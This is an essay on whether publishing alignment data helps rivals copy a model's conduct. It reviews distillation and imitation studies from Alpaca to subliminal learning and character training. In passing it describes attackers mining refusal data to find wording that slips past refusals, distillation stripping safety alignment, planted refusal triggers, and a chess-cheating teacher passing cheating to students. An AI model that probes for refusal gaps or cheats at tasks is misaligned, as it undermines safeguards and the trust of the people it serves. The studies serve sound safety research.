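If a dataset did help rivals copy a model's conduct, that might be a good thing. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends that states keep control of the methods that make AI more capable and publish the methods that keep it safe. For example, a US project might find a better way to detect deceptive outputs. If the project classifies the method, its adversaries keep using less safe systems, and the risk that one of them loses control of its AI stays the same. If the project publishes the method, the adversaries become safer too. The proposal argues that this gain would far outweigh the small loss of US lead, because the method doesn't help anyone train a bigger model.

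It would have states publish training code and procedures, evaluations, and the results of attempts to make models misbehave. It doesn't list datasets, though its demand for "full reproducibility" would be hard to meet without them. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a partly speculative essay, adds two harms of secrecy that apply to companies as well. A developer may release a model that a competitor's unpublished work would have made safer, and several teams may unknowingly spend time on the same problem.

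Anthropic has published part of what it uses to shape Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) carries the CC0 1.0 deed, which allows use "by anyone for any purpose without asking for permission", including by a competitor training a model. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* gives transparency as the reason, so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviors Anthropic intended, make informed choices and offer useful feedback. It doesn't say that Anthropic wants competitors to copy Claude. Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's lead authors, gave similar reasons in a talk at Yale, speaking only for himself. He also hoped for "a rich ecosystem of different approaches to AI" (Carlsmith, 2026), which doesn't suggest that he wanted developers to copy one approach.

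Still, the constitution Anthropic published is useful to rivals. They can use it as Anthropic does, to create and grade training data, a use Carlsmith considers more important than giving the model instructions. Askell and colleagues call Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success, so the company presumably judged that publication would do it little harm. Keeping the text secret also mattered less by then, because Weiss had already extracted it from the model. Anthropic didn't publish the conversations and rankings that Claude produces from the constitution, but it said it aims to release further materials helpful for training.

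Companies may have more to lose from release than the LessWrong proposal acknowledges. It says that alignment methods don't help anyone "build better products", which is hard to believe of an assistant whose honesty and judgment are part of what customers pay for. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists a reputation as "the only safe lab" among the possible motives for withholding safety work. It also cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues on why self-driving car companies are reluctant to share crash data, in which one interviewee guessed that everybody hopes to have "the only dataset that has all the secret information".

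A second difficulty is that alignment work and capability work overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as an alignment technique and helped turn language models into profitable products. Tan (2026), in *Notes*, suspects that AI companies have a store of alignment research they can never publish because it is too close to their post-training secrets. The LessWrong proposal acknowledges that some methods serve both purposes. It recommends removing the details that help capability where possible and otherwise tolerating a small downside.

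Removing material from a dataset should be easier than removing it from a method, because a developer can drop individual records and leave the rest usable. But the explanations that worked so well for Anthropic are also the records most likely to contain worked reasoning, so removing them all would probably make the dataset less effective.

Releasing the data would also do good only if rivals wanted their models to behave like Claude. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude for censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A company doing that has its own idea of how a model should behave and is unlikely to adopt all of Claude's behavior. Copying only part of the data could also backfire. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't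 serve the person, may learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. A rival that copied Claude's refusals without the reasons for them might end up with a model like that.

The most serious objection is that people could use refusal data to attack the original model. Besides reversing preference labels, they could read the records to see which harmful requests the developer had anticipated, then look for wording that the examples missed and rehearse on a copy trained from the same file. *On closed-door AI safety research*, which generally favors openness, makes an exception for details of successful attacks on released models, for much the same reason. This is a good argument for holding back records about weapons or malware. It is a much weaker argument against releasing conversations like those in Anthropic's ethical-advice set, which would tell an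 attacker little about how to get past a refusal.

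## What cheap imitation of ChatGPT achieved in 2023

In early 2023, researchers got their first good chance to test how closely an outsider could copy a chatbot. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier, and in February Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models that academics could train further. Within weeks, university groups were training LLaMA on the output of OpenAI's models and reporting nearly equal quality for a few hundred dollars. Those models are long obsolete, but the experiments still matter because a follow-up study measured style and knowledge separately and found very different results for each.

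### Alpaca

The Stanford model Alpaca began with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe showing these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as examples and having it write more. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers, nearly all written by text-davinci-003, for less than $500 in API fees, or about one cent each.

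The student was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size.) Supervised fine-tuning took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

The five students on the team then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, chance could easily move the result by seven percentage points either way, so Alpaca might have been somewhat worse or better. The test prompts asked for things like emails and social media posts, for which a fluent answer is usually good enough. The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who warned that the test might be too small and narrow.

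Alpaca picked up the habits of its teacher model, including answers shorter than ChatGPT's, but it made up facts more often than its teacher. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, it gave Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

The Alpaca team put a demo online and later took it down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". They had said at launch that the model lacked adequate safety measures for general use. They also forbade commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms ban using its output to develop competing models.

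### Vicuna

Later the same month a group from several universities released Vicuna, which it trained without querying OpenAI's models, so it had no API bill. Many people were posting their ChatGPT conversations on a website called ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes collecting about 70,000 of them, removing the poor ones and training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on ChatGPT's side of each exchange. Training took a day on eight chips and cost about $300. The conversations also gave the group a large set of prompts from real users, whereas Alpaca's makers had to generate their prompts.

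Vicuna became known for reaching "90%" of ChatGPT's quality. That figure came from 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, which its developers wrote with GPT-4's help. GPT-4 then read pairs of answers and scored each answer out of ten. Vicuna's scores totaled 638 and ChatGPT's totaled 693, a ratio of 92 percent. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on 45 percent of the questions.

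The 90 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with the base LLaMA model, it gave Vicuna 694 points and LLaMA 513. LLaMA often failed to follow instructions, yet by this measure it had 74 percent of Vicuna's "quality". Vicuna also scored 56 points more against LLaMA than against ChatGPT, so the scores depended heavily on which models GPT-4 was comparing. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was a poor judge of code and mathematics, but these caveats got less attention than the 90 percent.

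### Testing the copies on facts

Both results suggested that anyone with $600 could have a commercial chatbot. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, May 2023). The team trained student models on ChatGPT's answers, varying the models from 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters and the training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Like Vicuna's makers, the team didn't need the API for its main dataset, which combined ShareGPT conversations with ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and from chat servers.

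About 70 paid raters compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. So far, these results agreed with those for Alpaca and Vicuna.

The team then ran standard tests with right and wrong answers, covering exam questions in many subjects, facts from Wikipedia, programming and, in a later version of the paper, school mathematics. Students trained on the broad mix of conversations did no better on any of them than the base model without that training, and sometimes did worse. Adding more imitation data didn't help, but using a larger base model steadily raised the scores. The comparison between base models is slightly imperfect because the smallest, GPT-2, was older and differed from LLaMA in more than size. But the 13-billion-parameter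 LLaMA student also did better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Imitating one narrow skill worked much better. For factual questions, the team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of a test called Natural Questions. For summaries, it collected ChatGPT's versions of 200,000 passages and tested the students on news articles. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), the conference version of the paper, gives these scores:

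| Model | Training on ChatGPT's answers | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad conversations | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | The tested skill only | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | The tested skill only | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

On factual questions, narrow training closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT, while broad training widened the gap by 5. Part of this is probably due to format, since the test requires answers of a word or two and a model trained to chat loses points for longer ones. The 6,000 training questions can't have taught the model many of the facts it was tested on. More likely, they taught it to give short answers from what it already knew, which fits the researchers' view that fine-tuning mostly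 trains a model to draw on knowledge it already has.

### Why the raters were misled

The raters were responding to a real change, because the students' style had become very similar to ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues measured this by comparing each student's answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. They also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt to get a rough upper limit on similarity, since ChatGPT's own answers vary.

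| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Words in common with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
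| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By the end, imitation had closed 77 to 100 percent of the gap on every measure, and more than half of that improvement came from the first 20 million tokens.

One example in the paper shows how this could fool people. Someone asks how one reinforcement learning technique improves on an older one. ChatGPT and the student both give an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the student's is entirely wrong, but only a reader who knows the subject could tell. The raters were crowd workers without special expertise. The researchers had removed the coding prompts because such workers couldn't judge them reliably, but errors on some of those prompts might have been easy to demonstrate.

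GPT-4 was only slightly better than the crowd as a judge. It favored ChatGPT a little more but followed the same trends, so Vicuna's score was probably also due largely to style. Alpaca's judges were experts in language models, but they judged everyday writing tasks on which Alpaca had few chances to be wrong.

The student models also picked up some of ChatGPT's restraint. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to draw offensive text out of a model, they produced significantly less of it than the base model, and less still as the imitation data grew. The researchers also saw them decline questionable requests as ChatGPT did. Nobody had chosen the training conversations to teach this restraint. However, a score for offensive language is a crude measure of a model's values.

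### How little data LIMA needed

LIMA, a model that Meta and several universities described the same month, showed how few examples a base model may need before it behaves like an assistant, though it wasn't an imitation of ChatGPT. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, around 750,000 tokens. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform tone, and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks.

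Raters compared LIMA with other chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better 43 percent of the time against GPT-4 and 65 percent against text-davinci-003. LIMA also beat a version of Alpaca that LIMA's developers made by training the same base model on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis* to explain this. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its initial training, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. Some of their smaller experiments fit the idea well. LIMA's training data had no conversations longer than one exchange, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns in longer conversations. After the team added 30 sample dialogues to the training data, it failed in 1 of 46. In another experiment, training a smaller model on up to 16 times as much data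 from one source did not improve it, but more varied prompts and better answers did.

The raters again judged general quality, with all the weaknesses just described. The team said that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky or hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed an assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request. LIMA learned the manner of a helpful assistant from these examples, but it did not reliably spot bad intentions. It responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When one user wanted to secretly put something in the food of a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA suggested a drug and how to give it.

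LIMA also does not show that 1,000 examples could copy a *particular* assistant. The model was meant to learn a good general style, and no one measured whether its answers resembled those of any other model.

Later work has made the hypothesis more precise and narrower. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how much information someone must add to a model before it does a task well. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

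$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $P$ is a program that can use the model, and its length includes any training data or extra parameters it carries. The hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once the model is available. Nobody can compute $C$ exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. For some tasks, the team found programs of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph.

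However, the very short programs worked on models that had already been through post-training. Models that had only been pretrained typically needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores. A rival can avoid this by downloading a post-trained model and adjusting it instead of starting from a base model. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the result doesn't show how much information it takes to change a model's values.

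Critics of the hypothesis point out that skill keeps improving with more post-training. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites 2024 work by Raghavendra and colleagues in which style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving. If that is right, the hypothesis holds for style but not for skill.

### What this means for a dataset

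Imitation in 2023 copied ChatGPT's manner much better than its knowledge. Manner is a large part of what alignment data teaches, and a released dataset would have added little to that part. When ChatGPT used a list, the best Berkeley imitation model also used one 81 percent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT did so 83 percent of the time, so OpenAI's own data would probably have raised the model's figure by no more than two points. The largest remaining gap was in choice of words, and even there querying ChatGPT had closed about three quarters of the original gap.

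This is an inference from an upper limit, since nobody outside OpenAI could train a student model on OpenAI's data and compare the two. It also covers only what the team measured, mostly layout, length and tone on ordinary requests. Unusual requests that bring out a model's values may have been rare in the conversations people chose to share.

The dataset probably wouldn't have supplied the missing knowledge either. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training a weak model on a stronger model's answers can teach it to guess, because it learns to state facts it has no basis for. The answers in an alignment dataset would carry the same risk, since their writers have the original model's knowledge in mind. Both arguments that release adds little therefore seem to have been partly right, because the rival already had what it needed to copy the style and no small dataset would have supplied the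 knowledge.

The Berkeley researchers also thought companies with much stronger base models had little to fear from imitation, but companies relying on a freely available base model and a private fine-tuning dataset were "comparatively more vulnerable". If two groups have equally good base models, they wrote, either can easily mimic the other's persona and behavior without paying for the fine-tuning data. On this view, keeping the dataset secret protects a company least when its rivals' base models are as good as its own.

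"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" acknowledges two limits. The researchers trained the student model only on finished answers and didn't use ChatGPT to grade the student's own attempts, which might have worked better. They also collected whatever people had posted instead of choosing prompts to fill the student's gaps. The original 2023 abstract calls imitation "a false promise", but the 2024 conference abstract is milder and grants that imitation can be useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output.

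### What has changed since 2025

In 2023, imitators had no base model as good as ChatGPT's, but free models have improved enormously since. By January 2025 anyone could download Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Alibaba that scored 84 percent on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored about 75 percent on the same problems in DeepSeek's tests. Imitators starting from a model like Qwen have a much smaller knowledge gap to close than those who started from LLaMA.

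Imitators also began to train on reasoning traces. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,000 difficult questions and collected a Google Gemini model's reasoning and answers through its API. They chose 1,000 of these examples for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained the Qwen model on them for 26 minutes on 16 chips. Qwen's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, rose from 26.7 to 50 percent. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop made it reason longer and raised its score to 56.7 percent, compared with 60 percent for the Gemini model.

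In 2023, training on conversations with ChatGPT had brought no improvement in mathematics. The reasoning traces aren't the only reason for the difference. The later student model was also far stronger, and its training aimed at one kind of skill, which had already worked better in the Berkeley study. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) isolates the effect of the traces by training students to use websites with and without the teacher's reasoning. The student completed 41.5 percent of test tasks with the full reasoning, 33.6 percent without it, and 31 percent or less when each piece of reasoning was cut short.

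DeepSeek did the same thing on a much larger scale with its own model as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training several free models on 800,000 examples from R1, with no reinforcement learning. A student with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent on the AIME 2024 math competition, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4o and 16 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on graduate-level science questions it scored 33.8 percent, well below GPT-4o's 49.9 and Claude's 65. Imitation could now teach a tiny model to work through a math problem at length, but it still didn't supply much scientific knowledge.

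DeepSeek also compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The model trained by imitation scored 72.6 percent on AIME, and the one trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47 percent. A similar result can take much less data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) raised a base model of that size from 16.8 to 61.2 percent by training it on 920 of R1's answers, which put it ahead of three models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems. But the advantage varies. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) notes that imitation won by less than two points on average when the French company Mistral made the same comparison.

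A few reasoning traces can improve a model a lot, even when many of their answers are wrong. Only 53.6 percent of the answers in the s1 dataset were correct, by its makers' own grading. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that training on wrong solutions hardly hurt a student model, and that its gains depended on the structure of the reasoning, such as stopping to check a step or going back to try another way. This is close to the 2023 finding, because the student is still copying a style. But it now copies a way of working, and a model that already knows the mathematics gets more answers right when it works that way.

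Training on a small dataset helps much less when the student model is weak or the problems are very hard. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared students trained on the 1,000 s1 examples with DeepSeek's students, which were trained on 800,000. At 32 billion parameters, both students scored about 60 percent on graduate science questions, but on AIME the s1 student scored 37 percent and DeepSeek's scored 83 percent. At 1.5 billion parameters, the s1 student scored 43 percent even on easier mathematics, compared with 82 percent for DeepSeek's.

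Studies differ on Lambert's point that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) supports it and adds that reasoning traces from an unrelated family of models often worked worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) instead recommends choosing the better-performing teacher once a developer has confirmed that distillation helps. A rival who queries models can try several teachers and keep the one that suits its own model, but with a released dataset it would have to use the traces provided.

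These experiments measured mathematics, science, code and web tasks, so they change the conclusions about copying skills far more than those about copying conduct. They affect the case for secrecy in one respect, because Muennighoff and colleagues could collect Gemini's reasoning through an ordinary API, while developers of the leading closed models now hide their models' reasoning. A dataset that included raw reasoning traces would have added little to what a Gemini customer could collect in January 2025, but today it would give a rival traces that the API doesn't provide.

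## Whether values and refusals carry over to an imitator

Evaluations of distilled models focus on skills. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that they don't check whether the teacher's safety traits carry over. The few studies from 2025 and 2026 that do look at conduct together suggest that manner carries over easily, even between unrelated models. Whether refusals carry over seems to depend much more on which prompts the imitator sends and which answers it keeps.

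### Telling the copy from the original

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, treats copying as a guessing game. A judge sees answers that come from either the teacher or the student and guesses which model wrote them. If $b$ is the true source and $b'$ the guess, the judge's advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = \left|\Pr[b'=b]-\tfrac12\right|$$

A judge who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 0.5. A low advantage means only that this judge failed on these prompts.

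Hasan generated 5,000 prompts in ten categories, ranging from coding and summarization to conflicting instructions. Of these, 600 are "safety-boundary" prompts on subjects such as medicine, law, privacy and security. The teachers were 3-billion-parameter models from the Qwen and Llama families, and each student was a smaller, already post-trained model from the same family as its teacher. Hasan trained the students on their teachers' answers to 4,000 of the prompts and kept the other 1,000 for testing. The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on.

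Distillation made the students much harder to tell from their teachers. One trained classifier could distinguish the Qwen student from its teacher 78 percent of the time before distillation and 60 percent after. Another classifier's accuracy on the Llama pair fell from 66 percent to 50 percent, which is chance. Hasan also showed a separate Llama model the Qwen teacher's and student's answers to the same prompt, and counted only the cases where it made the same choice when the answers were shown in reverse order. It picked out the teacher 66 percent of the time before distillation and 58 percent after. This judge still did best on prompts about style and format, prompts with typos and other noise, technical subjects and coding, and was close to chance on safety-boundary prompts.

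A trained classifier gave a different result for Qwen. It did best on safety-boundary prompts, at 58 percent, but scored only 50 percent on the same category for Llama. I would not give the disagreement much weight, because the published fractions are consistent with test sets of only 24 to 48 answers per category.

 A coin flipper would get at least 28 out of 48 right about one time in six.

Hasan also measured refusals by checking whether the student declined or answered cautiously whenever the teacher did. The Qwen student agreed with its teacher 86.1 percent of the time after training on 500 answers and 87.6 percent after 4,000. Over the same range, the similarity in meaning between their answers rose steadily, from 0.834 to 0.863. The agreement figures appear to cover all 1,000 test prompts. Most of those prompts give a model no reason to refuse, so disagreeing on one in eight is a worse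 result than it would be on prompts chosen to test refusals.

Eight times as many queries brought the student's wording closer to the teacher's but hardly changed its refusals. A model with half a billion parameters may be too small to recognize risky requests, in which case the teacher's own alignment data wouldn't have helped much either. Or the prompts may have been too loosely chosen to show which requests the teacher refuses, in which case a better set of prompts would be valuable. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

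### Habits in tool use

An imitator might also pick up a model's habits as an agent, when it calls tools to get a job done. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models from eight developers simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and compared each model with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that finish the same task must share some steps, so the researchers set aside the tools that every successful model used and looked at the optional ones. In one exchange request, Claude and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 both began by looking the customer up by email, while GPT-5 went straight to a search by name and zip code.

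| Model | Agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on optional tools |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% |
| Kimi-K2 (without thinking) | 70.2% |

The thinking version of Kimi-K2 matched Sonnet's optional choices slightly more often than Anthropic's Opus did. It also wrote like Claude, with the same cheerful "Excellent!" and "Perfect!". Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Kimi-K2's developer, of distilling Claude, but these results are only weak evidence for that. The version of Kimi-K2 without thinking agreed with Claude less often than GPT-5 did.

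A controlled experiment in the same paper is more useful. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 customer-service sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen's score for similarity to Claude in tool habits rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its score for similarity to DeepSeek R1, which played no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Qwen had become more like Claude in particular, beyond any general improvement as an agent.

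So one company's model can learn the manner of another's from a few hundred ordinary transcripts. Some of these habits, such as checking with a customer before changing an order, are close to what people mean by conduct. But they come up in nearly every session, unlike a model's response to a request for help with a crime.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, might seem to give imitators a teacher's values without extra effort. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model receives a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers. They train a student on the rest, without the instruction, and ask it to name its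 favorite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. In Feng and colleagues' version of the experiment, a student trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favored cats named the cat 87 percent of the time. That student had the smallest possible LoRA add-on. When training could change all of the student's parameters, the figure was 3 percent, and producing the effect took far more data.

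Cloud and colleagues explained this by the student and teacher starting from the same base model. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and let the hidden preference shift the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. If $J$ is the matrix that describes how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters, the teacher's outputs shift by about $J\Delta$. A student that takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's will change its parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between that change and the teacher's is

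$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever the training text is about, so the student moves at least partly toward the teacher and may pick up the preference. The argument fails for a student with a different base model, because its parameters don't correspond to the teacher's and the shift $\Delta$ has no particular meaning in its parameter space.

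Experimental results mostly agree. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between OLMo and Qwen models. Compared with the untrained student, the preference rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it fell in four of the six tests.

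Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some transfer between different base models. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small research models, and compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
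|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians exclude failed runs, so the typical effect between different models was even smaller. A shared base model isn't strictly necessary for transfer, but without one, little carries over.

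Even with a shared base model, the effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers when the test used the same standard system message as the training, and in 13 percent when the test had no system message. The untrained model mentioned them in 9 percent. Feng and colleagues reject the claim in the title because enough data produces the effect without LoRA. Tang and colleagues also reject it.

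Subliminal learning can also pass on cheating, not just a preference for an animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher that cheated at chess, and the student tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent before training. But the teacher and student again had the same base model. The student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, and the newest closed models don't return those probabilities.

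A rival such as DeepSeek or Alibaba trains its own base models, so it can't expect them to pick up much of Claude's character from Claude's answers about unrelated subjects. The same limit applies to a released dataset. Claude wrote much of the data that Anthropic used to train Claude, and some of that data's effect might come from this hidden channel. If so, the data would work less well on anyone else's model. No experiment described here measures how much of the effect comes from that channel.

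Ordinary prose, however, can pass a preference between model families. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues call *phantom transfer*, a teacher model with a hidden preference for something, such as the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions. The experimenters removed every answer that seemed to refer to it, yet students from other model families still acquired the preference from the remaining answers. Follow-up work found that these answers held faint traces of the preference, and that people and models could often identify it by reading them. A rival's model can therefore pick up an attitude that runs through a teacher's answers, even if few of them state it.

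### The claim that safeguards are lost

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain" safeguards against uses such as developing bioweapons. By September it had made the stronger claim that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer", without giving test figures.

Some safeguards can't carry over to an imitator because they aren't in the model. Anthropic runs separate classifiers that block certain requests, and it can require suspicious users to verify their identity. A model trained on Claude's answers can't learn these safeguards, and an alignment dataset wouldn't contain them either.

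When safeguards in the model itself fail to carry over, the likely reason is how distillers select their training data. They choose the prompts, and the campaigns Anthropic describes mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, where requests rarely call for a refusal. A base model doesn't refuse consistently, and supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches it the behavior in the examples. Distillers can find most of the few refusals they collect by searching for phrases like "I can't help with that", and can delete them because they teach the model nothing about coding.

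Training on harmless answers might also weaken refusals that the student already had. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reported that safety alignment broke in students trained only on a medical model's safe answers, which included no refusals or safety labels. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers that refused almost every time a planted trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behavior, but students trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit substantially more. Refusing in response to an arbitrary trigger is probably harder to learn than ordinary refusal, though, because most models can already recognize a request for a bomb as dangerous.

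Other evidence suggests that a teacher's values can carry over. Berkeley's 2023 student models became less toxic by imitating a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) uses a mathematical model borrowed from physics, which implies that a student can reach a higher level of safety if its teacher is good at recognizing hazards. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that agents trained by an unsafe teacher became more destructive when their instructions were ambiguous, though explicit prohibitions largely held. This shows that a student's defaults can shift toward its teacher's. A careful teacher might make those defaults safer, but the study doesn't establish this.

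These findings are compatible if what an imitator learns depends on the prompts used to collect its training data. It learns some of the teacher's restraint from a broad sample of conversations, but very little from a sample of coding tasks. On this reading, Anthropic is probably right about rivals who want only skill. But a rival who wanted Claude's refusals could copy them through the API by making dangerous requests and training on the replies.

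Safety tests of a model accused of being distilled can't show on their own whether values and refusals carry over. If a Kimi or Qwen model helps with a dangerous request, the cause may be the distillation or a lack of safety training by its developer. If it refuses, the developer may have trained it to. A proper test would be to train one base model twice, with and without the teacher's answers, and give both versions the same dangerous prompts.

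The loss of safeguards matters to the secrecy argument only if the rival wants those safeguards. A rival that does would save some effort by having the dataset. If the dataset included records about weapons, the rival might also lower its risk of being banned, since an account that asks thousands of questions about weapons is more likely to be banned than one that asks thousands about Python.

### Training a character from a description

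A rival may be able to produce a chosen character without the developer's data or model. Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and colleagues published a full method for this in *Open Character Training* (2025). They wrote 11 short constitutions, each with about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Others describe characters that are sarcastic, loving, devoted to human flourishing, or secretly malicious.

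They then trained three freely available models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, in two stages:

1. A larger open model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The student answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. Each pair of answers becomes a preference pair, with the larger model's answer as the better one, and the student trains on the pairs with DPO.
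2. The partly trained student writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations with itself. It then trains on these by supervised fine-tuning. The aim is to fill in details that the constitution leaves out.

To measure the result, the researchers gave a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary prompt, and a judge model read the answer and judged which trait it had adopted. From 25,000 such choices, the researchers ranked the traits by how strongly the model preferred them. The rankings of the three models had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the same constitution.

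So ten sentences were enough to give models from three companies nearly the same character. These characters held up better against attempts to break them than characters set by a system message, and the models' scores on standard ability tests barely changed. However, GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so some of the agreement may reflect how that model portrays and scores each trait.

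The method changes how a model behaves more than which requests it accepts. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own voice. Llama had learned to decline in its original post-training, so a rival who started from a raw base model would have to teach refusal separately.

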